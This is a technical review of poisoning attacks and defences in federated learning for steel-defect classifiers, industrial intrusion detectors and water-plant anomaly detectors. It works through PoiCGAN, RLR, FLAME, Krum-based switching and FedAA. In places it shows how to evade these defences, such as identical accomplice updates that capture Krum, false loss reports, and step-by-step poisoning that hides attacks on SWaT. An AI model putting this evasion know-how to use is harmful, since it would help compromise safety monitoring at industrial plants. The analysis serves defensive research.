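In a steel mill, a camera photographs the sheet as it leaves the rollers, and a classifier names the defect in each picture. Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a form of federated learning for such classifiers in *Adversarial Federated Consensus Learning for Surface Defect Classification Under Data Heterogeneity*, where the plants have uneven data but are all honest. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) considered dishonest plants in *PoiCGAN* and designed an attack specifically for jointly trained classifiers of industrial images.

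PoiCGAN is a targeted attack that poisons the training data. The attacker chooses a source class, such as scratches, and a target class, such as inclusions (foreign particles in the steel), and tries to make the shared model classify every scratch as an inclusion. The attack needs no trigger, so the error occurs on ordinary images.

### Why flipping labels is not enough

The simplest attack is label flipping, in which a compromised plant relabels its images of scratches as inclusions. The honest plants are training the same model to label scratches correctly, so the compromised and honest plants push its parameters in opposite directions.

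In this opposition, the honest side often wins, which is probably why Zhang and colleagues measured such low success for flipped labels on digits and photographs. The coordinator can also see the opposition, because it concentrates in the parameters that separate the two classes, and Auror looked for that concentration.

Liu and colleagues argue that flipping the labels on real pictures makes a malicious member's model too abnormal. They therefore use a generative adversarial network to produce artificial training pictures that have the features of the source class but are not copies of real examples.

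### Conditional generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator, $D$, estimates the probability that an image is real. In the conditional version, both networks also receive a label $y$, and $D(x \mid y)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is a real picture of class $y$. $D$ should therefore give a realistic picture of a scratch a high probability with the label "scratch" and a low one with the label "inclusion".

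Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator sees real images with their labels and generated images with the labels the generator was given, and adjusts its parameters to tell them apart. Then the generator adjusts its own parameters so that the discriminator will rate its next images as more likely to be real. Both steps use the same objective, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator to lower:

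$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x \mid y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z \mid y) \mid y)\big)\big].$$

If the discriminator gives a real image 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the objective is $\log 0.9 + \log 0.8 = -0.33$. If it gives both 0.5, the objective falls to $-1.39$. Ideally, the generated images are so close to the real ones that the discriminator can do no better than giving both 0.5.

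Generated images also have legitimate uses in the steel industry. Liu and colleagues took the design of their two networks from an earlier system for classifying steel defects, which used generated images to make up for a shortage of labelled ones.

### Changing what the discriminator accepts

PoiCGAN keeps this procedure and changes some of the discriminator's examples. Let $s$ be the source class and $t$ the target class. The discriminator still sees pictures of all the other classes with their correct labels. But the pictures of the source class now carry the label $t$, and the discriminator learns to accept them as real. Its loss, which training lowers, becomes

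$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_i,\, i \neq s}\big[\log D(x_i \mid y_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_s}\big[\log D(x_s \mid t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z \mid t) \mid t)\big)\big].$$

The middle term, which is new, rewards the discriminator for accepting a scratch as a real inclusion. The generator always receives the label $t$, so it learns to draw scratches when asked for inclusions. Its images therefore already have the wrong label, and nobody has to change the labels afterwards.

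The generator's own loss is printed in the paper with the wrong sign, since lowering it would make the images easier to recognise as fake. This is presumably a misprint, because the text states the opposite aim.

The first term still includes correctly labelled pictures of inclusions, but scratches labelled "inclusion" outnumber them, which pushes the generator towards drawing scratches. Each training batch contains as many pictures of the source class (scratches) as of all the other classes together. With six equally common classes, the discriminator therefore receives five scratches labelled "inclusion" for every real inclusion. This fits the sample images that Liu and colleagues show, which come to resemble the source class as training goes on.

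On one dataset, the attack's success first rose as the generator was trained for longer, then fell. The early images resembled the source class too little to teach the classifier anything about it. The late images were so close to real ones that the attack amounted to ordinary label flipping, with the same conflict with honest members. This is the study's best evidence that artificial images add something to the attack, although it comes from a single dataset.

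### Steel, power lines and textures

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets.

| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Training images | Test images | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEU-CLS | Steel-surface defects | 6 | 1,260 | 540 | 94.4% |
| InsPLAD | Power-line faults | 4 | 2,250 | 146 | 88.4% |
| Kylberg | Material textures | 28 | 3,920 | 560 | 99.2% |

The paper's own table gives Kylberg six classes, but its text gives 28 classes of 160 pictures, and the image counts fit 28.

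The steel and power-line datasets have no fault-free class. The six steel classes are all defects, and the four power-line classes are rust, corrosion, missing caps and birds' nests. The test therefore shows a model misclassifying one fault as another, which might send a repair crew to clear a nest when a cap is missing, but it does not show a cracked sheet passing inspection. The same method might achieve that with a dataset that included defect-free sheets, but a model's distinction between a crack and clean steel may be harder to disrupt than its distinction between two defects.

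The simulated federation had 20 members. In each of 200 rounds, the coordinator sampled 10 of them and combined their updates with FedAvg. The attacker controlled 40% of the members. From round 50 onwards, these members trained only on poisoned images. In the main test, they did not enlarge their updates.

The attack success rate averaged 83.97% over the three datasets. The abstract gives this number as the gain over earlier attacks, but the results section gives it as the rate itself. The three earlier attacks used for comparison scored 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points lower, or roughly 53% to 68%. One was plain label flipping, another altered the updates while imitating honest behaviour, and the third searched for the target class that was easiest to reach.

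Mean accuracy under PoiCGAN was 85.13%, about 9 points below the 94.0% without an attack. The earlier attacks lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on average. Some loss is unavoidable when an attack makes a model misclassify most of one class. Misclassifying 84% of one class lowers overall accuracy by about 14 points if there are six equally common classes, but by only 3 points if there are 28.

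Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the malicious models resembled honest ones. They used principal component analysis to reduce each model to two numbers, then calculated the distance between the average malicious model and the average honest one. On the power-line data, this distance was about a sixth as large for PoiCGAN as for the other attacks. But reducing networks with millions of parameters to two numbers discards most of the differences between them, so tests against actual defences are stronger evidence.

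### How 40% of the members become 80% of a class

Four compromised companies out of ten is a lot to assume, and those four can supply more than 40% of the training on scratches. If all ten train on the same number of images in a round, and the honest companies' images are split equally among six classes, each honest company spends a sixth of its training on scratches. Together, the six honest companies supply one company's worth of correct training on that class. The four malicious companies train only on scratches labelled as inclusions, which adds four companies' worth of wrong training, or about 80% of the total for scratches.

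With one malicious member and nine honest ones, the same calculation gives 1 against 1.5, or 40%. This is a rough estimate, because updates do not add up so simply. But it may explain why the attack works without enlarged updates, and why its success on the power-line data rose with the share of malicious members.

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) argued in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* that an attack without a trigger has to enlarge its updates to overcome the honest members, so clipping would stop it. PoiCGAN is a counterexample, at least when 40% of the members are malicious.

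### RLR, a vote on each parameter

The defence that Ozdayi and colleagues proposed, the robust learning rate or RLR, keeps the ordinary average but sometimes reverses it. For each parameter $i$, the coordinator counts how many members want to raise it and how many want to lower it. If the difference reaches a threshold $\theta$, the parameter moves by the average as usual. Otherwise, it moves by the same amount in the opposite direction:

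$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \;\;\,\eta & \text{if } \left| \sum_k \operatorname{sign}\big(\Delta_k^{(i)}\big) \right| \ge \theta, \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the factor by which the coordinator multiplies the average update.

The reversal is meant to undo changes that only a few members want. In the earlier chalk example, nine members send 0 for the second parameter and the attacker sends $+0.5$. The vote is 1, which is below any sensible threshold, so the reaction to chalk shrinks by 0.05 instead of growing by 0.05. (An honest plant that alone had learned about a rare mark would see its contribution reversed too, which is worse than having it ignored.)

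When 10% of members were malicious, a backdoor in a model trained on small pictures of clothing worked every time under FedAvg and never under RLR. Accuracy was 92.9% under RLR, compared with 93.4% under FedAvg. With 40% of members malicious, RLR still blocked the backdoor completely, but its accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 92.7% under FedAvg.

The formula helps to explain this cost. To stop $M$ attackers from passing a change on their own, $\theta$ must be at least $M+1$. If the other $K-M$ members all agree and the attackers vote against them, the difference is $K-2M$, and the honest members get their way only if this reaches $\theta$. Both conditions can hold only if

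$$M + 1 \le K - 2M, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad M < \frac{K}{3}.$$

With four attackers among ten members, the threshold must be at least 5, but six honest votes against four leave a difference of 2. RLR then reverses the average even though all six honest members voted the same way. Label flipping produces this kind of direct disagreement, whereas a trigger mostly affects parameters that honest members do not push strongly in either direction. A defence that works well against triggers when 40% of members are attackers may therefore do much worse against PoiCGAN.

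### FLAME, a filter followed by noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined three operations.

1. The coordinator compares the members' models by the angle between them, groups those that point in similar directions, and keeps only a group that contains more than half of the members.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length $S$ of all the updates in the round.
3. It averages them and adds random noise to every parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S$.

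The factor $\lambda$ comes from differential privacy, which uses noise to hide the influence of individual records. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that noise can also hide the influence of a poisoned record. Noise alone, however, lowers accuracy too much. In a test on network traffic with 40 malicious members out of 100, removing a backdoor completely required noise of 0.10, and accuracy fell to 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, noise of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

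FLAME also did well on small colour photographs. A backdoor disguised to resemble honest training worked 81.9% of the time without a defence. Under FLAME it never worked, and the model's accuracy was 91.9%. Under Krum and Auror, the same backdoor worked every time. Auror always sorts members into two groups, and Nguyen and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this by having a few members send random updates as decoys. The decoys form one group, and the other malicious updates end up in the same group as the honest ones.

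FLAME's filter can miss malicious updates that resemble honest ones. In one test, 80 of 200 members were malicious and varied the amount of poisoned data they used to spread their models across the gap between honest and malicious ones. With the filter alone, the backdoor worked every time. Adding clipping and noise reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero, although the filter still missed most of the attackers. Against such updates, FLAME depends on its noise, and the proof that the noise is enough covers only linear models.

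PoiCGAN is designed to produce this kind of resemblance, but it trains a much broader error into the model than a trigger does. Noise strong enough to erase the confusion between two defects would probably also erase much of what the model had correctly learned about telling them apart.

Small rounds cause a further difficulty. In a round of ten members, FLAME's group must contain at least six. If four members are malicious, only six are honest, so if one honest plant has unusual data, the group can reach six only by including an attacker. Liu and colleagues seem to have kept the malicious share at 40% in every round. If a coordinator instead drew ten of the twenty members at random, about 32% of rounds would include five or more malicious members, violating FLAME's assumption of an honest majority.

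### Success under three defences

Liu and colleagues tried each defence on one dataset. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with accuracy in brackets.

| Attack | Krum, textures | RLR, steel | FLAME, power lines | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 15.0 (86.9) | 25.0 (88.0) | 8.7 (88.6) | 16.2 |
| Altered updates | 10.0 (91.8) | 40.0 (82.0) | 13.0 (87.8) | 21.0 |
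| Easiest target class | 25.0 (86.3) | 55.0 (85.0) | 8.7 (86.2) | 29.6 |
| PoiCGAN | 75.0 (87.8) | 70.0 (77.3) | 56.5 (86.2) | 67.2 |

PoiCGAN did best under every defence, but the results do not show which defence is strongest, because the defences were not all tested on the same dataset. FLAME might have done worse on steel, or RLR better on textures. The mean of 67.17% combines three defence-dataset pairings, so it is weak evidence about any single defence.

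The test sets are also small. In the power-line data, each group by fault and type of equipment has 20 to 33 test images, so one image changes the success rate by 3 to 5 points. All four success rates under FLAME are consistent with a group of 23 images, the number for rust on one type of equipment. That would mean PoiCGAN succeeded on 13 images and the other attacks on two or three. If the 23 images were a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 37% and 74%. The choice of images can't explain a gap as large as 13 to 3, but retraining the models could change both numbers.

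The accuracies under FLAME seem to exclude the 23 attacked images, while the accuracy without an attack, 88.4%, seems to include them. The 88.4% fits a whole number of correct answers out of all 146 test images. None of the accuracies under FLAME do, but they all fit a whole number out of 123, which is 146 minus 23. If so, PoiCGAN's 86.2% would be 106 correct answers out of 123. Thirteen of the attacked images were misclassified, so even if the model got the other ten right, it would have 116 out of 146, or 79.5%. Accuracy would then have fallen by at least 8.9 points, rather than 2.2.

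On steel, accuracy under RLR was 77.3%, 17 points lower than with neither attack nor defence, so the loss is clear without recalculation. RLR itself probably caused some of that loss, but a coordinator that tested the model would have good reason to stop using it.

A coordinator could also test each class separately. PoiCGAN has no trigger, so the error shows up on any ordinary picture of the source class. Under Krum, the 75% success rate on textures is consistent with 15 misclassified test images out of 20, and a coordinator counting errors by class would see this at once. The change would be especially obvious because the attack started in round 50, after the model had had time to learn the class correctly. PoiCGAN can evade tests of overall accuracy at most, although Liu and colleagues present it as able to evade performance tests.

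Testing by class requires trustworthy pictures of every defect. The coordinator could ask each plant for a few dozen pictures of a common defect, but there may be only a handful of a rare one anywhere, and some of those may come from the attacker.

### Later defences on industrial images

Defences have rarely been tested on industrial images. *FedGuard* (2025), which covers federated learning in general, lists a high share of malicious clients and very uneven data among the conditions that existing defences handle badly. PoiCGAN was tested with a high share of malicious clients, and a federation of real steelworks might well have very uneven data.

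The closest match is *FedEDAuth* (2026), a defence for models that detect counterfeit computer chips in pictures. It compares members' embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to summarise each image, so the coordinator does not need the images. In the test, five of the 50 members had put artificial scratches on all their pictures as a trigger. The defence ranked these five as the most suspicious in every trial and clearly separated them from the honest members. When half of the members were malicious, one of them became harder to distinguish from the honest members.

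A member that scratches every picture is fairly easy to find. PoiCGAN's pictures are less conspicuous, but the method might still detect them because it measures, among other things, how far a member's images lie from the average of their class. Scratches labelled as inclusions should lie far from other plants' inclusions. This check relies on the attacker reporting its embeddings honestly, but a member that controls its own software could send false ones.

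*FedDyMem* (2025) trains a joint anomaly detector on pictures of normal products. One test simulated accidental contamination by mixing pictures of some defective products into every member's training data. Another test gave pictures of one type of carpet to only one of five members, to check whether averaging would suppress a rare but normal product. A defence against PoiCGAN would also need to pass this second test.

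## Dishonest members in shared intrusion detectors for industrial networks

A network intrusion detector monitors traffic between the machines in a plant and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. If several sites train a detector together, the intruder it is meant to catch may already control a machine at one site, and that machine's traffic goes into the training data.

### What the detector learns from traffic

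Software first groups the packets between two machines into flows and describes each flow by numbers such as its duration, the packets sent each way, their average size and the delays between them. Industrial traffic tends to be repetitive, because the same controllers exchange the same kinds of message all day. A port scan, in which an intruder tries one connection after another to see which ones a machine accepts, produces quite different numbers.

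Some detectors learn from flows labelled "normal" or "attack". Others learn only from normal traffic, often with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. After training, it reconstructs normal flows well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

In *Federated Learning for Network Anomaly Detection in a Distributed Industrial Environment*, Dehlaghi-Ghadim, Markovic and colleagues tested joint training on traffic from a simulated bottle-filling factory. They worked at the Swedish research institute RISE, Mälardalen University and Westermo, which makes industrial network equipment. For about 90 minutes they scanned ports, guessed passwords, tampered with messages and gave machines wrong addresses, while recording the traffic at three switches. Each switch carried a different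 part of it. Password guessing made up 23% of the flows at one switch and 2% at another, so a detector trained at a single switch may have few examples of attacks that are common elsewhere. Pooling the records would solve this, but security rules can forbid zones of a network from sharing them.

The usual score for such detectors, F1, combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that raise an alarm:

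$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Dehlaghi-Ghadim and colleagues appear to calculate it separately for normal and abnormal flows and average the two scores by frequency. Since 75% of their flows were normal, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.65. Neural networks trained at one switch averaged 0.53 on the traffic from all three. Combining the three networks gave 0.74, and training one network on pooled data gave 0.83. The combined version averaged the networks' outputs, not their parameters, so it was not FedAvg. Random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote, did better, averaging 0.77 when trained at one switch and scoring 0.89 when combined and 0.86 when trained on pooled data. Joint training clearly helped, but the test included no dishonest switches.

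### Teaching the detector to accept an attack

If the detector learns from labelled flows, a compromised site can relabel its attack flows as normal. If it learns only from normal traffic, there are no labels to change, so the attacker sends attack traffic while the site collects training data. Either way, the shared model learns to accept that traffic. The attacker can then use the same malware at another member's plant without setting off the alarm.

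Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, the year before they published FLAME. The members were home network gateways, which learned the normal packet sequences of each type of device. All the gateways were honest. The attacker controlled only devices behind some of them, and made these devices mix their ordinary messages with traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and similar equipment.

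The attacker had to keep the amount of malicious traffic small, because each gateway already ran a detector that discarded traffic it recognised as malicious. Across five types of device, the attacker could add malicious traffic equal to about 37% of the normal traffic, on average, before the detector flagged it. In a federation of 100 gateways, adding 35% at 20 of them was enough to make the shared model accept all the malicious traffic. The model also accepted all the normal traffic, so there were no false alarms to arouse suspicion.

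With 25 poisoned gateways, the coordinator's two-group filter, similar to Auror's, caught a dose of 30% but missed one of 20%, and the attack at 20% succeeded completely within three rounds. Clipping the updates and adding noise also failed to stop the 20% dose, and at the highest noise level the detector raised false alarms on almost 6% of normal traffic. FLAME later combined these defences, with better results.

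These were household devices, but a factory also has cameras and sensors that an intruder could take over.

Random label flipping does much less damage. Huang, Otal and Canbaz (2024), in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments*, tested it on traffic in DNP3, a protocol for industrial control systems, with federations of three to five small computers. One member gave random wrong labels to 70% of its flows in six of the eleven classes. Under plain FedAvg, the attack lowered the shared model's accuracy only slightly from about 70%, and adding honest members weakened the effect further. The drop was probably small because random labels pull the model in many directions at once. Attackers can do more harm by choosing the labels. *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* reports a 10.53% fall in accuracy with very few compromised members,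 mainly in the classes the attackers targeted.

### A defence that switches to Krum when an update is too long

Robust aggregation takes computing time and discards information from honest members, so a coordinator might prefer to use it only when something looks wrong. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, by Alhelou, Singh and Wang at the University of Essex and Zhejiang University, describes a defence built on this idea. The coordinator always uses FedAvg in the first round, then follows three steps in each later round.

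1. It computes the length $\lVert W_i \rVert$ of each member's update, then the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these lengths.
2. It flags every member whose length exceeds $\tau = \mu + k\sigma$. The setting $k$ was 1 in the hardware trial.
3. If it has flagged nobody, it uses FedAvg. Otherwise it runs Krum on all the updates, including the flagged ones, and takes the number of flagged members as the number of attackers.

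The detector is an autoencoder that compresses 42 traffic features to eight numbers. Alhelou and colleagues trained it on Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of normal traffic and 14 types of attack, including floods of requests, password attacks, port scans and ransomware. They divided the data among five simulated sites with about 323,000 samples each. Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez, in *Beyond the Black Box*, regard Edge-IIoTset as a general dataset that does not represent modern threats to industry, so good results on it may not carry over to a plant.

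With no attack, joint training gave an F1 of 0.837, compared with 0.662 for detectors trained at a single site. In the main attack test, two of the five sites multiplied their updates by 50.

| Aggregation | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.428 | 0.272 | 1.000 |
| Median | 0.821 | 0.988 | 0.702 |
| Krum | 0.827 | 0.989 | 0.711 |

In the FedAvg row, the detector raises an alarm on every flow. It catches every attack, but only 27% of its alarms are correct, because 27% of the test flows are attacks. None of the reported results measure the more dangerous outcome, a detector that misses one kind of malware but otherwise works normally.

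In 10,000 flows with the same share of attacks, the detector would catch only 1,976 of the 2,719 attacks even when every member is honest. It would also raise about 25 false alarms. With dishonest members and Krum as the defence, it would catch 1,933 attacks, so Krum limited the damage well in this test.

### Four rounds on five Raspberry Pis

Alhelou and colleagues then ran the whole system on five Raspberry Pi 3B computers, with a laptop as the coordinator. Member 3 multiplied its updates by ten and member 5 reversed the sign of its own. The traffic of members 2 and 5 also changed during the trial.

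| Round | Rule used | Members flagged | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FedAvg | no check | 0.836 | 0.724 |
| 2 | Krum | 2 | 0.831 | 0.717 |
| 3 | Krum | 1 | 0.824 | 0.707 |
| 4 | Krum | 1 | 0.820 | 0.700 |

The paper's headline F1 of 0.828, with 40% of members malicious, is an average over four rounds, including a first round with no attack. Excluding that round lowers the average only to 0.825. The steady decline in F1 matters more, but four rounds are too few to tell whether it would have continued.

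The trial also does not show whether the length test found the attackers. Reversing an update's sign does not change its length, so the test cannot catch member 5 from the reversal alone. The second member flagged in round 2 may have been member 5 or the honest member 2, since either could have stood out because its traffic had changed. In rounds 3 and 4, the coordinator flagged only one member although two were malicious.

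The test usually flags one member even when everybody is honest. Suppose five honest members send updates with lengths 24.0, 24.1, 24.2, 24.3 and 24.4. The mean is 24.2 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the threshold is 24.34 and the last member exceeds it. The threshold moves closer to the mean as the differences between members shrink, so even a very small difference can get a member flagged. If the lengths of five honest updates vary like random draws from a normal distribution, the coordinator flags at least one member in about 90% of rounds.

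A larger $k$ would cause fewer false alarms, but in a small federation it would also miss attackers. If a share $p$ of the members send updates of the same large length and all the others send updates of the same small length, the attackers' lengths lie

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, no matter how long their updates are. This comes to 2 for one attacker in five and 1.22 for two in five. With $k = 1.5$, the coordinator could therefore never flag two equally long malicious updates among five, because they raise the standard deviation along with the mean. When half of the members are malicious, the result is exactly 1, so even $k = 1$ catches nobody.

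In simulation, F1 fell from 0.821 when 40% of members were malicious to 0.434 when 50% were. Alhelou and colleagues attribute this to the theoretical limit of median-based defences, but the length test alone could produce the same drop.

Frequent switching also removes the speed advantage. The check took 2 to 3 seconds per round, FedAvg 1 second and Krum 8 seconds. Alhelou and colleagues give an average of 4 to 5 seconds per round, but they count FedAvg as 60% of the work when it ran in only one round of four. By their own timings, the four rounds took 31 to 34 seconds, while running Krum in every round would have taken 32. All of this work ran on the laptop, so switching did not reduce the load on the Raspberry Pis. The network has only about 4,100 parameters, and Krum needs only ten distances, one for each pair of the five updates, which a laptop can compute in well under a second. Most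 of the 8 seconds was probably overhead, such as file handling.

### A change in traffic or an attack

Normal traffic changes when a plant installs a machine, updates its software or starts making a new product. Researchers call this concept drift. An honest site whose traffic has drifted may send an unusual update, as the steelworks with the new camera did.

During development, Alhelou and colleagues tried two tests for drift that compare a site's current data with older reference data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of a feature. If it compared 323,000 samples with as many older ones, even a gap of half a percentage point would count as drift. The population stability index sorts the values of a feature into bins and calculates

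$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of current and older data in bin $i$. A value above 0.2 counted as drift. If short and long flows used to be equally common, a change to 70% short flows gives 0.17 and a change to 75% gives 0.27, so only the second would count.

When a test detected drift, the site trained for two extra passes on recent data and the coordinator lowered its weight. In simulation, gradual drift had reduced F1 from 0.837 to 0.712 and sudden drift had reduced it to 0.689. These measures raised it to 0.825 and 0.819 respectively. But neither test identifies why the data changed. Attack traffic that an intruder adds to a site's records also changes the distributions, and the extra passes would then train the model further on that traffic. The tests also need data that the coordinator does not have, so each site would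 have to run them and report the results honestly.

The version on the Raspberry Pis has no drift tests and relies on the length test for both problems. Alhelou and colleagues argue that Krum also deals with drift, because it filters out unusual updates whatever their cause. That protects the other sites but does not help the honest site whose traffic has changed. If Krum never selects that site's update, the shared detector will keep flagging its new machine as an intruder. Alhelou and colleagues do not report how well the model worked on member 2's changed traffic, so the trial's F1 scores do not show this effect.

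Nobody can infer an update's cause from its length, so no choice of $k$ can separate the two cases. The plant's engineers have better evidence, because they can check whether a new controller was installed on the day the traffic changed and investigate any device that starts contacting new machines. These checks would help an honest plant find a compromised camera, but a dishonest plant could falsely claim that it had installed a new controller.

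### Staying below the threshold, or crossing it on purpose

An attacker can avoid the length test by sending updates of ordinary length. If two of five equal members reverse the sign of an otherwise typical update, the average shrinks to a fifth of the honest one:

$$\frac{3 \times (+1) + 2 \times (-1)}{5} = +0.2 .$$

Training slows greatly, but all the updates are the same length. The low doses of malware traffic that Nguyen and colleagues used would probably also go unflagged, since the poisoned models were about as far from the honest ones as the honest ones were from each other. If the coordinator flags nobody else, it uses FedAvg and includes the poisoned models in the average.

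An attacker may gain more by triggering the switch to Krum, because an update that Krum selects has all the influence instead of a fifth. One compromised member could send a very long update to make the coordinator use Krum, while an accomplice sends a carefully disguised one in the hope that Krum selects it.

Two accomplices can do even better by sending the same long update. Their lengths are 1.22 standard deviations above the mean, so the coordinator flags both and runs Krum with two assumed attackers. Krum then scores each of the five updates by its distance to only $5-2-2 = 1$ neighbour. The distance between the accomplices' identical updates is zero, so Krum selects their model. In the published tests, Krum withstood two sites that enlarged their updates by 50, presumably because their updates differed. It also withstood a simulated Sybil attack, in which several members work for one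 attacker, but the paper does not specify whether their updates were identical.

### Weighting members by their loss

Vu, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning in IoTs Anomaly Detection*, avoid a threshold altogether. In their method, FedAA, every site trains an autoencoder and reports its loss $L_i$, the reconstruction error on normal data that the site has set aside. The coordinator gives less weight to sites with a high loss:

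$$p_i = \ln\frac{\sum_j L_j}{L_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

If nine of ten sites report a loss of 0.004 and the tenth reports 0.012, the tenth gets 5.8% of the weight instead of 10%. This mild penalty helps an honest plant with complicated traffic, but it also leaves a poisoned site with more than half of its normal influence.

Vu and colleagues tested FedAA by adding random noise to the data of 25% or 50% of the members. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine commercial devices, the honest members' average F1 under FedAA was 0.682 without an attack and 0.738 at both noise levels. Under plain averaging, which has no defence, it was 0.682 without an attack, 0.645 with 25% of the members noisy and 0.719 with 50%. Since the undefended model served honest members better with half the federation noisy than with none, this kind of noise apparently does little harm, and the test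 is weak evidence of how FedAA would handle deliberate poisoning.

FedAA relies on poisoned data producing a high loss, but each site reports its own loss and can report a false one. If the tenth site in the example reports a loss of 0.0004, it gets 18.5% of the weight, and if it reports 0.000004, it gets 31.5%. A site can get arbitrarily close to 100% of the weight by reporting a low enough loss.

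The attacker may not have to lie about its loss. An autoencoder easily reconstructs simple, repetitive data, such as a flood of nearly identical requests. A site that fills both its training data and its reserved data with such a flood could honestly report a very low loss. FedAA would then give extra weight to the member that is teaching the detector to accept floods. Pinto and colleagues observed a similar effect in simulated sensor readings from a water network. Some concealed attacks had an abnormally low reconstruction error because the false signal was a flat line. Vu and colleagues leave attackers who gradually increase the dose to future work.

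A coordinator with its own test data can check the members' figures. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) examined this in *BRFID* with three sites that each trained a random forest on network traffic. One site flipped some of its labels, and the coordinator pooled all the trees and let them vote. The combined detector's accuracy never fell by more than 0.02 percentage points, because the 200 honest trees outvoted the 100 poisoned ones. FedAvg does not have this protection. On a shared test set, the malicious site's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33% when it flipped 60% of its labels and to 97.65% at 40%, but only to 99.82% at 20%. A site that mislabelled only one rare kind of malware would probably stand out even less, unless the coordinator already had examples of that malware to test with.

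## Checking training data against the physics of water plants

A water plant can also look for intruders in its process data, the tank levels, flow rates and pump states that its controllers record every second. An intruder who makes a full tank look nearly empty, so that water keeps flowing in until the tank overflows, may send no unusual network traffic, but the false level soon disagrees with the other readings. Such disagreements can also expose false training data, so a coordinator can check for them as well as checking the updates.

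### Detectors that reconstruct sensor readings

Detectors for process data are often autoencoders, like those for network traffic, but they reconstruct short sequences of readings from several sensors at once. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, describe a typical version. If $x_k^{(i)}$ is the reading of sensor $i$ at time $k$ and $\hat{x}_k^{(i)}$ is its reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when

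$$\min_{k} \, \max_{i} \left| \hat{x}_k^{(i)} - x_k^{(i)} \right| > \tau ,$$

where $k$ runs over the last few time steps. The error at each step is that of the worst sensor, and it must stay above the threshold $\tau$ throughout the window, so one noisy reading does not set off an alarm. In most of their tests, the readings ran from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ and $\tau$ was 0.2. A tank level that is wrong by 0.3 for the whole window raises an alarm, and one that is wrong by 0.15 does not.

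This hinders an intruder who only falsifies readings. According to CONCORDIA's *Anomaly detection for industrial control systems (ICS)*, a summary of the same group's research, intruders could evade an earlier detector only by giving up any physical effect. Poisoning avoids this problem by changing the detector first.

Processes drift, so plants retrain their detectors on recent data, which gives attackers an opportunity. Kravchik and colleagues assumed that the intruder controls one sensor and knows the detector, and that the plant retrains only on data that raised no alarm. Their simpler attack works in small steps.

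1. The intruder tries a signal halfway between the normal one and the planned false one.
2. If that signal would raise an alarm, the intruder takes a smaller step.
3. If it would not, the intruder feeds it to the plant, and retraining teaches the detector to reconstruct it.
4. The intruder starts again from the new signal, until the planned one no longer raises an alarm.

They tested it on seven attacks from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, or SWaT. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) describes SWaT as a small but fully working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design that can produce five gallons of drinking water a minute. When the detector reconstructed two time steps at once, between 1 and 11 poisoned samples were enough to hide each of the seven attacks. With 30 time steps, the intruder could still hide six, using between 5 and 39 samples. A lower threshold also made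 poisoning harder. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold $\tau$ could go down to 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, so 0.2 was laxer than necessary.

A running plant reacts to false readings, which a recording cannot do, so Kravchik and colleagues repeated the attack on a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process, whose controllers respond to every false value. Without poisoning, four attacks that shut the plant down each produced between 73 and 349 alerts. After 4 to 11 poisoned samples, three of the attacks produced none, and the fourth produced 71 immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

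The intruder needs to know the detector. In 70 configurations, poisoned data designed for the autoencoder never hid an attack from a network with a different architecture. This requirement gives little protection in a federation, because every member receives the shared detector.

### One per cent of attack data in the training set

Plant staff can also poison their own detector by accident, for example by labelling data from an attack as normal. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) trained eleven detectors on normal SWaT data with added attack readings equal to 1–10% of the normal data.

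The damage depended heavily on the type of detector. One type measures the distance from a new reading to its fifth-nearest training reading, so a handful of attack readings in the training data can make a similar attack look normal. Its F1 score fell from 0.85 to about 0.34 at a dose of 1%. A recurrent autoencoder, which had the best score on clean data, fell from 0.88 to 0.44 at the same dose. An ordinary autoencoder declined gradually, from 0.87 to 0.57 at 10%. Principal component analysis started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.045.

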